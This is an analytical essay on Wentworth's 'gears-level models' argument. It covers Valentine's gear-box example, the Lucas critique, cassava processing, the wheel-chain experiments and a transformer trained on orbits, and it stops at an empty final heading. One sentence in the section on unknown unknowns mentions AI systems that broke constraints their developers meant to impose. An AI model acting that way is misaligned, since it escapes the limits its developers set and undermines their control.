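# "Gears-Level Models are Capital Investments": John Wentworth's Case for Mechanistic Understanding

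## What a gears-level model is and where the idea came from

A gears-level model describes a system's internal parts and how they connect, so that someone could prove it wrong by looking inside. Writers on LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence, coined the term. On 22 November 2019 John Wentworth, a researcher who posts there, published *Gears-Level Models are Capital Investments*, an essay about when such models are worth the effort. Wentworth argued that working out a system's internals takes a lot of effort, often a prohibitive amount. For a single task, it is usually easier to use a black-box method, a general procedure that works without knowledge of the internals, such as trying out hundreds of advertisements and keeping the best. But what a black-box method finds tends to hold only for that task, while knowledge of the internals carries over to later tasks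 on the same system. Wentworth therefore compares building a gears-level model to making a capital investment, because the work is done once and makes many later tasks easier. His own research on AI alignment follows the same reasoning.

The concept is older than Wentworth's essay. Valentine, another LessWrong writer, first taught it in a "flash class" (a very short lesson) at the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which develops and teaches techniques for clearer thinking. The lesson appears in the CFAR Handbook, which CFAR!Duncan (2022) posted online. In May 2017 Valentine turned the lesson into an essay, *Gears in understanding*, with the same diagrams.

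The idea of a gears-level model came out of an argument about fan fiction. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded LessWrong, was writing a long Harry Potter novel, and people kept giving him sensible reasons to think it would fail, such as that most fan fiction finds few readers and that he had not even read all the original books. As Valentine remembers it, Yudkowsky was not persuaded because he thought he understood what holds an audience and how readers spread the word, and he could see how the book might matter. The book did succeed. Valentine wanted to know what kind of understanding lets a person hold out against a crowd when the crowd is wrong, but not when it is right.

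### The box of gears

An opaque box has one gear sticking out of its left side and another out of its right. If someone turns the left-hand gear counterclockwise, an observer who can't see inside can't tell which way the right-hand gear will turn. Joe peeks into the box and reports that the right-hand gear will turn clockwise. His report is some evidence, and it gets stronger as more people look inside and agree.

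Removing the cover reveals a chain of meshed gears. Each gear turns its neighbour the opposite way, so the last gear turns the same way as the first if the number of gears is odd, and the other way if it is even. In Valentine's drawing, the chain turns the right-hand gear counterclockwise. Joe's report and the obvious reading of the gears cannot both be right, no matter how many people agree with Joe. An observer still needs evidence that the obvious reading matches the real box, but such evidence is more useful than another opinion.

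Valentine offers three tests of how far a model has this quality, and expects that there are more:

1. If the model makes a prediction and the prediction fails, how much else can you infer from the failure?
2. How incoherent is it to imagine the model being accurate while one of its variables takes another value?
3. If you forgot the value of one variable, could you work it out from the rest?

The closed box does badly on all of these. An observer who guesses wrong about the right-hand gear learns, at most, whether the number of hidden gears is odd or even. Either direction fits what the observer knows, and an observer who forgets the answer has to turn the gear again.

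With the cover off, reversing any one gear's direction would contradict the rest of the chain, and an observer who forgets a gear's direction can work it out from its neighbours. A wrong prediction is also informative. If the right-hand gear actually turns clockwise, the model is wrong, but only in one of a limited number of ways. For example, the second gear from the left might sit on a vertical track and slide upward instead of rotating. There are also only a few explanations for Joe's answer: he has a mistaken picture of a particular gear, he has a vague picture and slipped while counting, or he is lying. A few questions should show which.

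This requires more than ordinary falsifiability, and Valentine used invented creatures to explain the difference to a puzzled reader. If someone is told only that all blergs are fizzles, finding a blerg that is not a fizzle teaches them only that the claim is false. If they are also told the reason, that blergs eat snargles and everything that eats snargles becomes a fizzle, the same discovery shows that one of these two specific links has failed, even if nobody can observe a snargle.

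The idea also applies outside machinery. To add 25 and 18, a pupil adds 5 and 8, writes 3, carries a 1 above the 2, and gets 43. One pupil may carry the 1 only because a teacher said to, while another knows that it stands for ten of the 13 ones. If they counted out 25 tokens and then 18 more, and the total was not 43, the first pupil could conclude only that the method doesn't work for tokens. The second would conclude that there was a mistake in the sum or the count. The first can easily imagine a world where nobody carries and the answers still come out right, which the second would find absurd. If both forgot what to do when a column adds up to more than nine, only the second would reinvent carrying. Since both pupils get the same answer to every sum, they must differ in something other than the accuracy of their predictions.

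Valentine insists that having gears is separate from being accurate. Having gears is a property of a model, much as sharp lines are a property of a road map. A sharply drawn map can show roads that don't exist, so a model's accuracy has to be checked separately against the world. Models with few gears can also be useful. Valentine's model of his mother could explain either her loving a certain book or her not caring for it, and he sees no reason to stop using that model when choosing her a present. He also admitted in the comments that he had no precise definition of what it means for a model to have gears.

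### What the lid hides

Wentworth came closer to a definition in *Gears vs Behavior*, which he posted in September 2019, two months before the essay on investment. He imagines a gearbox with a crank on one side and a wheel on the other, and a contest to predict the wheel's rotation from the crank's. Hundreds of teams enter. They have hundreds of thousands of data points, 70% for fitting their models and 30% withheld for testing them. Several of the top teams combine their models into one that predicts the wheel's rotation very well. This is a black-box model, which relates a system's inputs to its outputs and leaves out whatever lies between.

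Two gearboxes, one with three gears and one with five, can produce the same turn of the wheel for every turn of the crank. The contest model fits both equally well, and no further data on cranks and wheels could distinguish them. A claim that the box holds three gears could therefore match every data point and still turn out to be wrong when someone opens the box. For Wentworth, the key feature of a gears-level model is that it makes falsifiable predictions about the internals, separate from the behaviour visible outside.

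Wentworth argues that the internals matter even to someone who only cares about the wheel, because claims about them open a side channel, meaning evidence about a system's insides that is separate from its input-output behaviour. You can learn as much from one look at the gears as from a great many turns of the crank. Knowing the gears also helps with distribution shift, a change in conditions that takes a system outside the range of the data behind a model. If all the data come from people cranking by hand and someone attaches a motor, the contest model has no data on such speeds, but a person who knows the gears can still work out what the wheel will do. The same is true if the box has a switch on top that disconnects the gears and nobody has ever thrown it. Wentworth concedes that black-box models can predict very well when data are abundant, conditions are steady and nobody tampers with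 the system.

A system's behaviour can reveal some of its structure to an observer who already knows something about the system. In the nineteenth century the Swiss astronomer Rudolf Wolf rolled a pair of dice 20,000 times and found small but real biases. A table of how often each face came up would be a black-box model. In a 1979 paper that Wentworth retells, the physicist E. T. Jaynes considered how dice are made. The last cut is the hardest to get even, which would leave one axis slightly long or short, and a face with more pips has slightly less material in it. Jaynes found that a short axis between the 3 and the 4, together with the effect of the pips, accounted for all the bias in the white die. Anyone who found that die could check the result through a side channel, by measuring the die with callipers.

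### The Phillips curve

Wentworth's main real-world case is the Phillips curve, a statistical relation that the economist Bill Phillips drew from almost a century of data in which unemployment tended to be low when inflation was high. Wentworth says central banks acted roughly as if keeping inflation up could hold unemployment down for good. In his account, people came to expect faster inflation and adjusted to it, and the relation broke down in the 1970s, when inflation and unemployment were both high for several years.

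The standard diagnosis is the Lucas critique, which Robert Lucas set out in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976). Lucas wrote the large economic models of the day in this form:

y(t+1) = F( y(t), x(t), θ, ε(t) )

Here y is the state of the economy, x the outside influences on it, including government policy, and ε a random shock. Economists estimate the parameters θ from past data. To compare two policies, they run the equation with two different sequences of x, keeping F and θ fixed. Lucas objected that F and θ summarise how people decide to spend, invest and set wages, and that those decisions depend on how people expect x to change. A new policy rule changes those expectations, and therefore changes θ. For example, workers who know that prices will rise 10% a year ask for 10% more pay, so inflation no longer makes them cheaper to hire.

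Lucas called these models' success at forecasting unquestioned, but argued that the features behind good short-term forecasts have nothing to do with judging policies. Forecasters kept refitting their equations and rarely used data from before 1947, which makes much more sense if θ drifts than if it is fixed. If θ drifts at random, a model's short-term errors can stay small even though the uncertainty in its long-run predictions is infinite. The gearbox contest has the same problem, because test data from the old conditions cannot show how a model will do under new ones. Edmund Phelps and Milton Friedman had meanwhile predicted the breakdown before it happened, using models that started from the expectations of individual people, whom Wentworth counts as the gears.

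The historical record supports the critique over long spans. Alogoskoufis and Smith, in *The Phillips Curve and the Lucas Critique*, used annual data for Britain from 1857 to 1987 and for the United States from 1892 to 1987, and found sizeable shifts in the wage equations whenever the process behind inflation changed. The two major shifts coincide with the end of the classical gold standard in 1914 and the collapse of the Bretton Woods currency system in the late 1960s. The evidence over a few years is less clear. Blanchard (1984), in *The Lucas Critique and the Volcker Deflation*, examined the change in American monetary policy of October 1979 and found little direct effect on the Phillips curve, at least until 1982, but a substantial effect on the relation between short-term and long-term interest rates. Lucas had said that people would mostly adapt slowly, so a lag of this length does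 not refute him, but it does suggest that a purely statistical relation can survive a change of regime for longer than the comparison to a gearbox switch implies.

Goodhart's law is closely related to the Lucas critique. It is the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking what it stands for once people pursue it as a target. In the November essay, Wentworth names Goodhart's law and distribution shift as persistent weaknesses of black-box methods.

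### A spectrum or a threshold

Valentine's essay describes having gears as a spectrum, from a set of unconnected facts to an axiomatic system with well-defined deductions. Kaj Sotala, another LessWrong writer, took the same view in a comment on Wentworth's November essay. Sotala's example was a wheel with adjustable weights that rolls down a ramp. An experimentally derived equation that covers many wheels and ramps has more gears than a record of the best weights for one ramp. But the physics behind the equation is still a black box, and every model is partly a black box because every explanation stops somewhere.

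Wentworth disagreed. He replied that every model has a lowest level, at which its parts are treated as indivisible. A black-box model has one part at that level, and any model with more than one has gears. He thinks the step from one part to two is a change in kind. A black-box method works on any system, but once a modeller divides a gearbox into two smaller boxes, the model applies only to systems that divide in the same place. Somebody has to check that no hidden crosstalk links the halves, and that check is already an investment. In return, the modeller can predict how one half will behave when someone hits the other with a hammer, even if the data include no hammer blows.

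Another reader answered that almost any model that makes assumptions and is not a look-up table would then have gears, so in practice people will want to know how many. The models Lucas criticized support this point. The big econometric models had separate equations for consumption, investment, wages and prices, and economic theory suggested a form for each, so they had gears by Wentworth's threshold. Lucas argued that they were still no guide to a new policy, because the parts themselves shifted with the policy. Wentworth describes the model that failed as a statistical model with no gears in it, which fits the bare Phillips curve better than the models Lucas was attacking. The threshold does mark a real change, because it is where a modeller first makes a claim about a system's inner workings that could be false and needs checking. But how useful that claim is varies enormously, and on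 that point Valentine and Sotala have the better argument.

In a 2021 LessWrong discussion, *Is “gears-level” just a synonym for “mechanistic”?*, some participants wanted to replace "gears-level" with "mechanistic", "reductionist" or "causal", and one was willing to drop the term altogether. "Causal" doesn't work for mathematics, because mathematical facts have no causes. Someone who has followed a proof has a gears-level understanding that someone who trusts an expert's verdict on it lacks, but neither has a causal model. The 2025 version of LessWrong's *Gears-Level* page includes both Valentine's tests and Wentworth's criterion, and says that the concept is hard to define.

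Wentworth himself had by then come to prefer another definition. In *Anatomy of a Gear*, from November 2020, he asked why people describe a gearbox in terms of gears, when they could treat it as one sealed unit or go all the way down to atoms. The velocities of n atoms come to 3n numbers, and nearly all of them are useless for predicting anything far away. The exception is their average motion, which gives the speed at which the gear rotates. That one number holds everything that the atoms in one patch of metal can reveal about atoms in a distant patch, or in the next gear along. The technical name for this is conditional independence. If s is the rotation speed, then

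P(far atoms | near atoms, s) = P(far atoms | s)

so that once s is known, the details of the near atoms add nothing. A good gear, on this account, is any chunk of a system that has such a short summary. Engineers design resistors to be good gears, so that the rest of a circuit depends only on resistance and current, and a nearby magnet makes no difference. The iron supplier of a preindustrial smith was a bad one, because quality varied so much that the smith had to know how each batch came about. A summary also serves only some questions. Rotation speed will not tell anyone what a gear sounds like when a hammer strikes it.

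In a December 2020 review of *Gears vs Behavior*, Wentworth wrote that he now thought this definition was better. He still considered the earlier one basically correct, but called it a black-box definition of gears-level models because it defines them by the questions they can answer and ignores how they are built. The newer definition addresses Sotala's worry about where explanation stops. Explanation can stop wherever a short summary is enough, with each gear deliberately left as a black box. The definition also makes being gears-level a matter of degree again, because summaries can be longer or shorter and the independence more or less exact. It also explains why so much of a good model still holds when the system is damaged. If a hammer breaks the middle gear of a chain, the gears on one side still turn with the crank and those on the other still turn with the wheel, so only the part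 of the model that joined them needs replacing.

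## The argument that understanding repays its cost

Wentworth begins *Gears-Level Models are Capital Investments* with a maze. People usually solve a maze by trying a path, carrying on while it seems to lead towards the exit, and turning back at dead ends. This black-box method works reasonably well on most mazes. A solver could instead start by looking for a chain of connected walls that runs across the maze with only one gap. Anyone who crosses from one side to the other has to go through that gap.

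If the start and the exit are on opposite sides, the solver can treat the maze as two smaller ones, from the start to the gap and from the gap to the exit. If they are on the same side, the solver can ignore everything beyond the chain, because a shortest path never goes through the gap only to come back. Finding the chain may not be worthwhile for a single trip, since it can take as long as solving the maze. But the chain doesn't depend on where the start and exit are, so someone who finds it once can use it for every later pair.

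Route-planning software does something similar with real roads. The counterpart of the gap is a separator, a set of junctions that divides the network into pieces. According to *Space-Efficient, Fast and Exact Routing in Time-Dependent Road Networks* (2019), every shortest path between different pieces has to use those junctions. *Customizable Contraction Hierarchies* (Bläsius, Buchhold and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that takes about six minutes to analyse Europe's road network this way and can then find the shortest distance between two random points in about 300 microseconds. If an ordinary search of the same map took one second, the analysis would save as much time as it took after about 360 trips.

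### Advertising car loans

Wentworth's business example is an online company that refinances car loans and wants more customers. Its marketing team could run A/B tests, showing different versions of an advertisement to different people and keeping whichever does best. The team could try hundreds of combinations of wording, banner image and landing page without knowing anything about the customers. Or it could get anonymized credit records of people with car loans and try to learn how they behave. Wentworth imagines the team discovering that subprime borrowers, who have poor credit, usually either go bankrupt or greatly improve their credit score within two years.

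He grants the black-box strategy two advantages. It is cheaper and easier, because the code is standard and nobody has to track down outside data. It also brings direct benefits when it works, whereas someone still has to turn a fact about borrowers into a better campaign. For the gears-level strategy he lists more:

- It can suggest ideas that nobody had thought of testing.
- When tests are expensive, as when a company adds a new advertising channel, it helps the team choose which ones to run.
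- It is usually less vulnerable to Goodhart's law. A team that simply maximizes clicks may end up attracting people who will never refinance a loan.
- It copes better with distribution shift. A new channel reaches a different audience, so the team has to restart its A/B tests, but a general fact about borrowers probably still holds.
- It lasts longer and applies more widely, so later work can build on it, while the team has to keep re-optimizing its advertisements as audiences change.

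A company can pursue both mechanistic understanding and quicker results that don't require it. How much it should spend on each depends on how long it will be around to use what it learns. Wentworth gives two extreme cases. A startup with six months of money left must show rapid growth to raise more, so it wants fast, cheap results and doesn't need them to last. A thousand-year-old vampire has seen every temporary advantage disappear, and cares only about knowledge that is general and lasting. In another of Wentworth's examples, a trader who tries to understand a market by simulating other traders' algorithms probably earns nothing until very late in the project. A startup could go bankrupt waiting for an investment like that to pay off, so its preference for fast results is reasonable.

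### Manioc

Wentworth warns anyone who takes the vampire's side against throwing out practices just because nobody can explain them. He quotes a story from Benjamin Ross Hoffman's essay *Reason isn't magic* about manioc, or cassava, a starchy root that contains cyanide. Indigenous South Americans prepared manioc by a long routine with no apparent purpose. The Portuguese took the plant to Africa without the routine, and people who ate it for years slowly poisoned themselves. Wentworth treats the routine as black-box knowledge. Generations of cultural trial and error had produced it, and it worked even though nobody could explain the chemistry.

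The gears-level model was very hard to obtain in this case. Many people fell ill before anyone knew that something was missing, and scientists then had to trace the illness to cyanide. With that knowledge, people can now test new cooking methods, check a particular dish, and breed safer plants.

Both the cooking and the breeding have since borne this out. In *Konzo prevention in six villages in the DRC*, Banea, Bradbury and colleagues (2015) studied konzo, a disease that permanently paralyses the legs and very probably results from cyanide combined with malnutrition. Of 4,588 people in the villages, 144 had it. The researchers taught women to wet cassava flour, spread it thinly, and leave it for two hours in the sun or five in the shade, which lets the cyanide escape as gas. Average cyanide levels in the flour fell from 19–41 parts per million to 8–12, and there were no new cases during the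 nine-month programme, which cost $16 per person. The study had no comparison villages, but 29 people in these six had developed konzo in 2013 alone, so chance is an unlikely explanation. In *CRISPR-Cas9-mediated knockout of CYP79D1 and CYP79D2 in cassava attenuates toxic cyanogen production*, Gomez, Berkoff and colleagues (2023) disabled two genes in three varieties of cassava, which eliminated cyanide from the leaves and roots.

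Wentworth goes too far, though, when he claims that traditional knowledge could do none of this. Cassava tastes bitter because of linamarin, which breaks down into cyanide. *Bitter taste receptors* (Wooding, Ramirez and Behrens, 2021) explains that experienced growers use the taste to choose varieties and to judge how much processing a crop will need, and that bitterness can also show whether the processing has worked. Mercier and Morin, in *Blind imitation or a matter of taste?*, doubt that the routine ever lacked an apparent purpose. Tukanoan women in Amazonia spend about a quarter of their day on cassava, but the laborious early steps make it less bitter and prevent immediate sickness. The last step, letting it sit for a few days, gives the bread a sourdough taste and a texture that people prefer. Mercier and Morin accept that the Tukanoans may have acquired that preference because they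 had always made bread this way.

Hoffman himself told the story to dispute its usual moral. He objected that nobody had counted the hours of work the African shortcut saved, or the people who would have starved without manioc. He also thought that critics of reason had picked a case where the harm was unusually hard to notice.

Gears-level models can also leave out something important. A plant breeder could understand exactly how cassava makes cyanide and still overlook how the cyanide helps farmers. In *Targeted mutagenesis of the CYP79D1 gene via CRISPR/Cas9-mediated genome editing*, edited cassava plants had less cyanide, but they also had thinner stems and were more vulnerable to insects. In the villages that Banea and colleagues studied, people grew almost only bitter, high-cyanide cassava, because thieves often took the sweet kind.

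### When the investment breaks even

Wentworth gives no figures, so the numbers here are invented for illustration. Suppose a gears-level model takes 40 hours to build, after which each problem takes 1 hour. A black-box method needs no preparation but takes 6 hours per problem. The model saves 5 hours each time, so it breaks even at 8 problems.

The attempt to build the model might fail, which is one reason Wentworth calls gears-level work risky. If there is a 50% chance of failure, and a failed attempt still uses up the 40 hours, the average saving drops to 2.5 hours per problem. The investment then breaks even after 16 problems.

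The system might also change. Suppose that after each problem there is a 10% chance of a change so large that the model no longer applies. On average, the model then lasts for 10 problems. Someone who is sure of building it spends 40 hours to save 50, which is worthwhile. Someone with a 50% chance of success can expect to save only 25 hours, which doesn't justify spending 40. But if they can recognize and abandon a failing attempt after 10 hours, the average time spent also falls to 25 hours, and they break even.

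In general, the investment pays if

p × s × n > C

where C is the average cost of the attempt, p is the chance of success, s is the time saved per problem, and n is the number of problems the builder can expect to use the model on. The startup has a small n and the vampire has an enormous one.

The saving depends on the alternative. Suppose the team could build a reusable black-box tool in 20 hours and then solve each problem in 2. The gears-level model is still 1 hour quicker per problem, but it takes 20 hours longer to build, so it saves time overall only after 20 problems. Wentworth would expect the tool to stop working sooner than the model. If the team has to rebuild the tool after every 10 problems while the model keeps working, the model takes less total time from the eleventh problem onwards. The case for a gears-level model over a good tool therefore depends heavily on how long each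 lasts.

### Objections in the comments

Satvik Beri, a LessWrong reader, pointed out that black-box approaches carry over well between fields, even if they often fail to generalize within one. A user may learn less about medicine from a neural network than from a model with explicit causes, but the same technique also works for recognizing images and transcribing speech. Beri added that this can put employees at odds with their employers, because an employee gains more from a skill useful at any company, while the employer generally wants the best solution for its own business.

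When another reader took up Beri's point, Wentworth distinguished the method from its results. He counted learning to run A/B tests as a capital investment because the skill is useful almost anywhere. The result of a particular test usually isn't one, because the team learns very little from it about the next system and has to start testing from scratch. This is a good answer for advertisements, but it assumes that each fitted model serves only one narrow task. It doesn't address the reusable tool in the example above, or a pretrained neural network that people apply to thousands of tasks.

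Another reader thought Wentworth saw a trade-off only because he was looking at cases where the two approaches are about equally good. Nobody makes a calculator by connecting transistors at random, because understanding the circuit is so much easier. Wentworth agreed in principle, but said that the approaches are competitive more often than people expect. Engineers use black-box optimizers to design arithmetic units, the core component of a calculator. They often combine the approaches by starting from a design they understand and letting an optimizer improve it. They can also start from a design that blind search has found and study it to learn why it works.

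The objection still has some force, because understanding sometimes takes less effort even for a single problem. One programmer in the discussion gave the example of debugging, saying that most programmers they knew agreed that working out what the code is doing is almost always better than changing things at random, although they sometimes resort to random changes when tired or stuck. In cases like this, there is no extra effort to recoup on later problems, so the comparison to a capital investment understates the value of the gears-level approach.

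Wentworth had also written that black-box methods can't find unknown unknowns. A reader replied that genetic algorithms, which repeatedly mutate and select candidate designs, can be quite creative. Wentworth asked readers to picture a box with dials on the outside. An optimizer may find a surprising combination of settings, but it can't find a dial that nobody has noticed.

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu et al., 2026) collects 26 cases of AI systems surprising researchers, and some fit this picture well. In the second game of its 2016 match against Lee Sedol, the Go program AlphaGo played a kind of move on the fifth line that players learn to make only on the third or fourth. Some players thought the operator had made a mistake, but the move helped to win the game. AlphaGo could always have played there, so this was a surprising setting of a familiar dial. Other systems in the collection broke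 constraints that their developers had meant to impose, and did things the developers had thought impossible. Even if these systems were still only adjusting the dials they had, as Wentworth could reply, those dials controlled more than the developers knew. Black-box search can therefore lead people to unknown unknowns, provided someone examines what it has found.

Another example in the same thread was a program that recognizes the primes up to 20. It could look them up in a list, or it could test whether a number is divisible by anything other than 1 and itself. Only the divisibility test also works for 23. The reader observed that a computer might find this test without any understanding, by trying every short program. Wentworth called this a black-box method for finding gears-level models, and said that finding such methods is one way to describe the core problems of artificial general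 intelligence. If these methods took little time, the 40 hours in the earlier example would shrink, and gears-level models would be worth building even to solve a much smaller number of problems.

### How much of a model to learn

Matt Goldenberg, who posts on LessWrong as mr-hire, made a broader objection in a July 2020 talk, *When Gears Go Wrong*. He mostly agreed with Wentworth, but thought people rarely asked whether gears were a good investment. Goldenberg tries to build deep models only in his main field, business, and around his most important current problems, which at the time meant procrastination. Elsewhere he considers it a waste. He still wants to know about many other models, because a problem that looks hard in one field may be easy when described in the terms of another. But he thinks a person can get 80% of the benefit for 20% of the effort by learning only what kinds of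 problem a model applies to and what kinds of solution it produces. Someone who knows roughly what game theory is for can recognize a suitable problem, then hire an expert or learn just the part they need.

In the invented example, Goldenberg's shortcut would take 8 hours and save 4 hours per problem, so it would recover that time after 2 problems. The full model would take another 32 hours and save 1 more hour per problem, so it would save more time overall than the shortcut only after 32 problems.

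Ben Pace, who was in the audience, replied that gears-level models take less work to build with practice. A fireman would need a long time to become a physicist, but might then start doing good research in biology quite quickly. Pace felt that he had become better at spotting the key constraints in an unfamiliar problem without weeks of research. Wentworth had made a similar point in the comments on his own essay, describing learning to build gears-level models as an investment that makes later ones easier to build. Goldenberg answered that people who learn gears only when they need them will naturally end up with the most widely useful ones. He accepted that some models are so widely applicable that people should learn them in advance, and said he was playing devil's advocate.

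Nobody has measured the 80% and the 20%. When Daniel Filan, an AI researcher, asked what experiments would test the idea, Goldenberg suggested watching how good problem-solvers work, but admitted that this wouldn't prove their way was the best. In a later comment, Goldenberg described the choice as a trade-off between how likely someone is to use a model, how useful it would be, and how much effort it takes to learn. Wentworth weighs the same factors, so he and Goldenberg disagree mainly about how large they usually are.

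Goldenberg's advice is also about learning models that already exist, which usually takes less effort and carries less risk than discovering new ones. Even if everyone followed it, somebody would still have to discover the models. The women who wetted their flour didn't need to know any chemistry, because other people had already worked out how cassava releases cyanide. A model that looks like a poor investment for one person can be a very good investment when thousands of others benefit from it.

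### "Permanent" and "forever"

Wentworth writes that working out a system's gears "yields dividends forever", and in his conclusion he promises permanent knowledge. In the marketing example he says more cautiously that gears-level insights tend to be permanent, but even that is too strong for the example. His imagined finding about subprime borrowers describes how people behave under the bankruptcy laws and lending practices of the day. It would probably outlast a banner image, but a new law could overturn it, much as a change in policy can overturn a relation like the Phillips curve.

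The chemistry of cassava is much more durable, since linamarin can release cyanide in any country or century. But Gomez and colleagues note that drought increases the amount of linamarin, and that unexpectedly high levels can make the usual processing inadequate. Someone who knows about cyanide can measure the new level and adjust the processing, so the model remains useful even when the old instructions become unsafe.

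Some knowledge lasts longer than other knowledge, and the road-mapping program of Bläsius and colleagues takes advantage of this. The layout of a road network changes much less often than travel times do, so the program repeats its six-minute analysis only when the layout changes. It adjusts to new travel times in little more than a second. Knowledge of the gap in Wentworth's maze is similarly reliable until someone makes another hole in the wall.

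The calculation depends heavily on whether knowledge lasts forever or only for a long time. If a model never stopped applying and there were always more problems to solve, even a small saving on each problem would eventually exceed the time spent building the model. But if each problem is followed by a 10% chance of a change that makes the model useless, a model that saves 5 hours per problem is worth at most 50 hours of work, even to the vampire.

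## What experiments and track records show

Wentworth's evidence that people can improve a system without understanding it comes from a wheel experiment that Maxime Derex and colleagues published in April 2019, seven months before his essay. *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment* (Högberg, Lombard and colleagues, 2024) calls it the Lille experiment, after the French city where it took place.

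The wheel had four spokes with a weight on each, and it rolled down a sloping track about a metre long. Participants could set each weight to any of 12 positions, giving 20,736 combinations. The wheel's speed depends on its moment of inertia and the position of its centre of mass. Weights close to the axle reduce the moment of inertia, which makes the wheel easier to spin. Weights further out at the top and on the leading side raise the centre of mass and move it forward, which gives the wheel a better start but also makes it harder to spin.

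Students worked in chains of five. Each had five tries and could see the previous person's last two settings and speeds. Over 14 chains, the average speed on the last try rose from 123.6 metres per hour for the first person to 145.7 for the fifth. The best possible wheel would have reached about 154. After their five tries, participants judged which wheel would be faster in each of ten pairs. The first people in the chains averaged 4.60 out of 10, and the last averaged 4.47. Each question had three possible answers, so guessing would have scored about 3.3.

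In another 14 chains, participants could also pass on a written theory of up to 340 characters. Speeds rose at about the same rate as before, and understanding again barely changed. But the theories strongly affected what people tried. Of the 56 people who inherited one, 15 received a theory about inertia, 17 one about the centre of mass, 6 both, and 18 something irrelevant. Those who inherited a theory about inertia mostly built balanced wheels, and then did better on the questions about inertia and worse on those about the centre of mass. A theory about the centre of mass had the opposite effect.

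This is awkward for Wentworth, who argues that knowing a system's gears suggests ideas nobody would otherwise have thought to test. In Lille, a correct but incomplete theory led people to test fewer ideas. Although they had all four weights in front of them, they stopped trying many of the useful positions.

Wentworth is only partly right to describe the participants' method as black-box optimization. A whole chain could try only 25 of the 20,736 combinations, so it could not have got so close to the maximum by searching blindly. The participants tended to put the centre of mass either on the axle or above and ahead of it, where it helps. They had some useful intuitions about rolling objects before they began, even if their scores didn't improve afterwards.

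### Did the test measure understanding?

The Lille result did not hold up when a group in Lyon repeated the experiment with a different test. In *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel*, one of the Lyon researchers recalls noticing that "no difference" was one of the three possible answers in Lille, and that it was always wrong. Participants might have assumed that each answer would be right about a third of the time, and so chosen "no difference" on some questions. The Lyon group removed this option, wrote two longer tests of 24 questions each, and also tested a control group that had never used the wheel. *Technical reasoning is important for cumulative technological culture* (Osiurak, Lasserre and colleagues, 2021) reported that understanding increased along with speed. A further experiment, *Technical reasoning bolsters cumulative technological culture through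 convergent transformations*, gave people only partial or degraded information from their predecessors, and again both increased.

Högberg and colleagues ran a third version in Gothenburg, with 90 people in 18 chains. They used the ten original pairs of wheels but removed the "no difference" option. Speeds rose as before, but test scores increased only slightly and did not correlate with speed. The misleading option therefore can't fully explain the flat scores in Lille. The ten-question test may be too short to detect a modest improvement.

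The Gothenburg researchers also graded the written theories from 0 to 4 for how much correct information they gave about inertia and the centre of mass. Grades rose by about 0.4 points per generation over the first four, and people with better theories tended to build faster wheels. Grades fell in the fifth generation, perhaps because those participants knew nobody would read what they wrote. Högberg and colleagues conclude that the original test was flawed because participants practised building wheels but were tested on comparing them.

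That complaint is reasonable for a test of what people learned from building, but it has less force against Wentworth, who cares whether knowledge carries over to a new task. Someone who understands why a wheel is fast should be able to compare two wheels they have never built.

It is also unclear how much gears-level understanding a good theory shows. In the Lille study, a theory counted as covering inertia if it included the rule that the wheel goes faster when the weights are close to the axle. A person could learn this link between settings and speeds from a handful of tries without knowing why it is true. The experiments had conflicting results on whether people got better at stating and applying such rules, and none of these measures would clearly distinguish someone who knew the rules from someone who also understood the mechanics behind them.

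### Changing the wheel

Wentworth argues mainly that understanding the wheel helps when the problem changes. If someone changed the weights or the slope of the ramp, the best settings could change so much that participants would have to start again. The mathematics would stay essentially the same, so anyone who had worked it out could calculate the new settings. The participants in Lille had no reason to work it out because they had only one wheel to improve. Wentworth predicted that people would be more likely to learn how the wheel works if they had to find good settings quickly for many different wheels and ramps. He compared this to the evolution of modularity, in which changing goals favour general structure.

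The Lille and Gothenburg experiments can't test this prediction, because everyone in them used the same wheel and ramp throughout. Researchers could test it directly by giving some people 25 tries on one wheel and others five tries on each of five wheels, then giving both groups an unfamiliar wheel. They would also need to record how long people spent learning. Each session in Lille took about 20 minutes, so a chain of five took about 100. A student who needed an eight-hour day to work out the mechanics would need to face about five new wheels to make up the time.

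In *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture*, O'Madagain and Tomasello (2022) make a similar argument about traditional crafts. They imagine an apprentice who watches adults wrap sinew around an arrow just below its stone tip. The wrapping seems to hold the tip on, but its main purpose is to stop the shaft from splitting on impact. If the apprentice moves somewhere without sinew and thinks the wrapping is there to hold the tip, she might use a copper ring, which would secure the tip but let the shaft split. If she knows the real reason, she will look for something that protects the shaft, such as a cloth wrap.

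They add that reasons are especially valuable when tests use up a lot of resources. A community would lose canoes if it compared ways of tying them up by waiting for a storm, but its members can judge whose explanation of a knot makes sense. These are thought experiments, and they assume that the reason people pass on is correct. The inherited theories in Lille show what can go wrong when a reason covers only half of the mechanism.

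### Predicting orbits without gravity

Machine learning lets researchers test the same system on new tasks. In Wentworth's data-science example, the black-box approach is to train a neural network or another generic learning algorithm. The gears-level approach is to study the subject, propose how the variables affect each other, and look for separate evidence that the proposal is right. Wentworth expects the gears-level approach to take far more work, but says the black-box approach often fails to generalize.

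Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested this with planets in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* They used Newton's laws to simulate 10 million sequences of planetary positions, then trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind modern language models, to predict the next position. On solar systems that were not in its training data, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect fit.

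The researchers then gave the network a new task on the same kind of system. Newton's law of gravitation says that the force between a planet and its sun depends on their masses, m₁ and m₂, and the distance r between them:

F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

They trained the network further to predict this force, first using 1% of the true values for our own solar system. Its predictions were poor. They then trained it on 10,000 solar systems and used a program to search for a formula that fit its predictions. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and all five were wrong. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), which doesn't include distance. The same procedure recovered Newton's law every time for a comparison model that had direct access to the masses, positions and velocities.

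This is good evidence that a model can make almost perfect predictions on one task and still have little that is useful for a closely related one. It is weaker evidence about whether gears are worth the effort, because the comparison model received the relevant quantities, while Newton had to work out which ones mattered.

Vafa and colleagues also studied the board game Othello, using five types of neural network that had learned to predict legal moves. When they trained a network to reconstruct the board, it often got the board wrong but the set of legal moves right. It had kept enough information for its original task and lost some of the rest. The researchers then tested the networks on new tasks, such as working out which colour had more pieces. Networks whose guesses on small artificial tasks depended more consistently on the state of the board also did better on these new tasks. Of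 the experiments here, this comes closest to testing Wentworth's claim about reuse, and it supports him. But the researchers chose new tasks whose answers depend entirely on the board, so knowing the board was bound to help.

### Kepler's ellipses and Newton's forces

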